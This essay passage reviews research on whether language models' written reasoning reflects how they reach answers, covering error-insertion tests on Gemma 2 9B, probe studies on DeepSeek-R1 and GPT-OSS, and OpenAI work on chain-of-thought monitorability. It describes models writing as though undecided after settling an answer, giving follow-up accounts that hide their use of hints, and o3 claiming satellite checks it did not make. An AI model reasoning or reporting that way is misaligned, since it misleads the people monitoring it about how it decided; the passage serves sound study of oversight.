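Jia and Mu's main experiment tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer at all. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had answered correctly in several steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the final answer was wrong, the written step had probably mattered.

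The model generally relied on its written steps more when the task was difficult for it. Errors in those steps led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on easy school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning. These differences partly reflect the kind of error, since only the school mathematics had altered numbers. But when Jia and Mu also altered numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic problems, the rate reached 64.5%. Misleading sentences caused wrong answers in at most about 24% of cases on that harder arithmetic, so the kind of error evidently mattered too.

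A low rate of wrong answers after an error could mean that the model ignored what it had written, or that it noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which had happened. In the cases where the error did not lead to a wrong answer, a judging model classed the error as ignored between 4% and 89% of the time, depending on the judge's instructions.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the written reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity, and asked another language model to identify the answer from the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, while the model was still writing as though it had not decided and long before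 the text revealed the answer.

On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal signal and its text improved at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two rates, where 0 means no mismatch. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the internal signal even on hard questions. We would expect recall to settle an answer early, but a model could also have inferred the answer quickly without showing the inference in its text.

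Neither study tested photographs or anonymous texts, but a model that recognises a familiar place or writer may similarly settle on the name before it writes its reasons. Some of the explanations models have given for such guesses seem to fit this pattern. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten that o3 had jumped to the Llano Estacado on too little evidence. Piper's long prompt for o3 warned the model that it tended to imagine having checked satellite images. In The Argument, Piper recalls that ChatGPT attributed her college essay to someone who would clearly go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living, which is much easier to see if one already knows who wrote the essay.

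Asking a model how it knew something is a poor way to find out. The reasoning it writes before it answers is usually a better guide. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes tests that change a model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether another model can detect the effect from the written reasoning. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and longer reasoning revealed more. When models were asked in follow-up questions whether they had used a hint, their replies revealed less than the reasoning they wrote before replying.

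These findings may be too optimistic for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the model can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Researchers can still alter a clue and see whether the answer changes, because that test doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.
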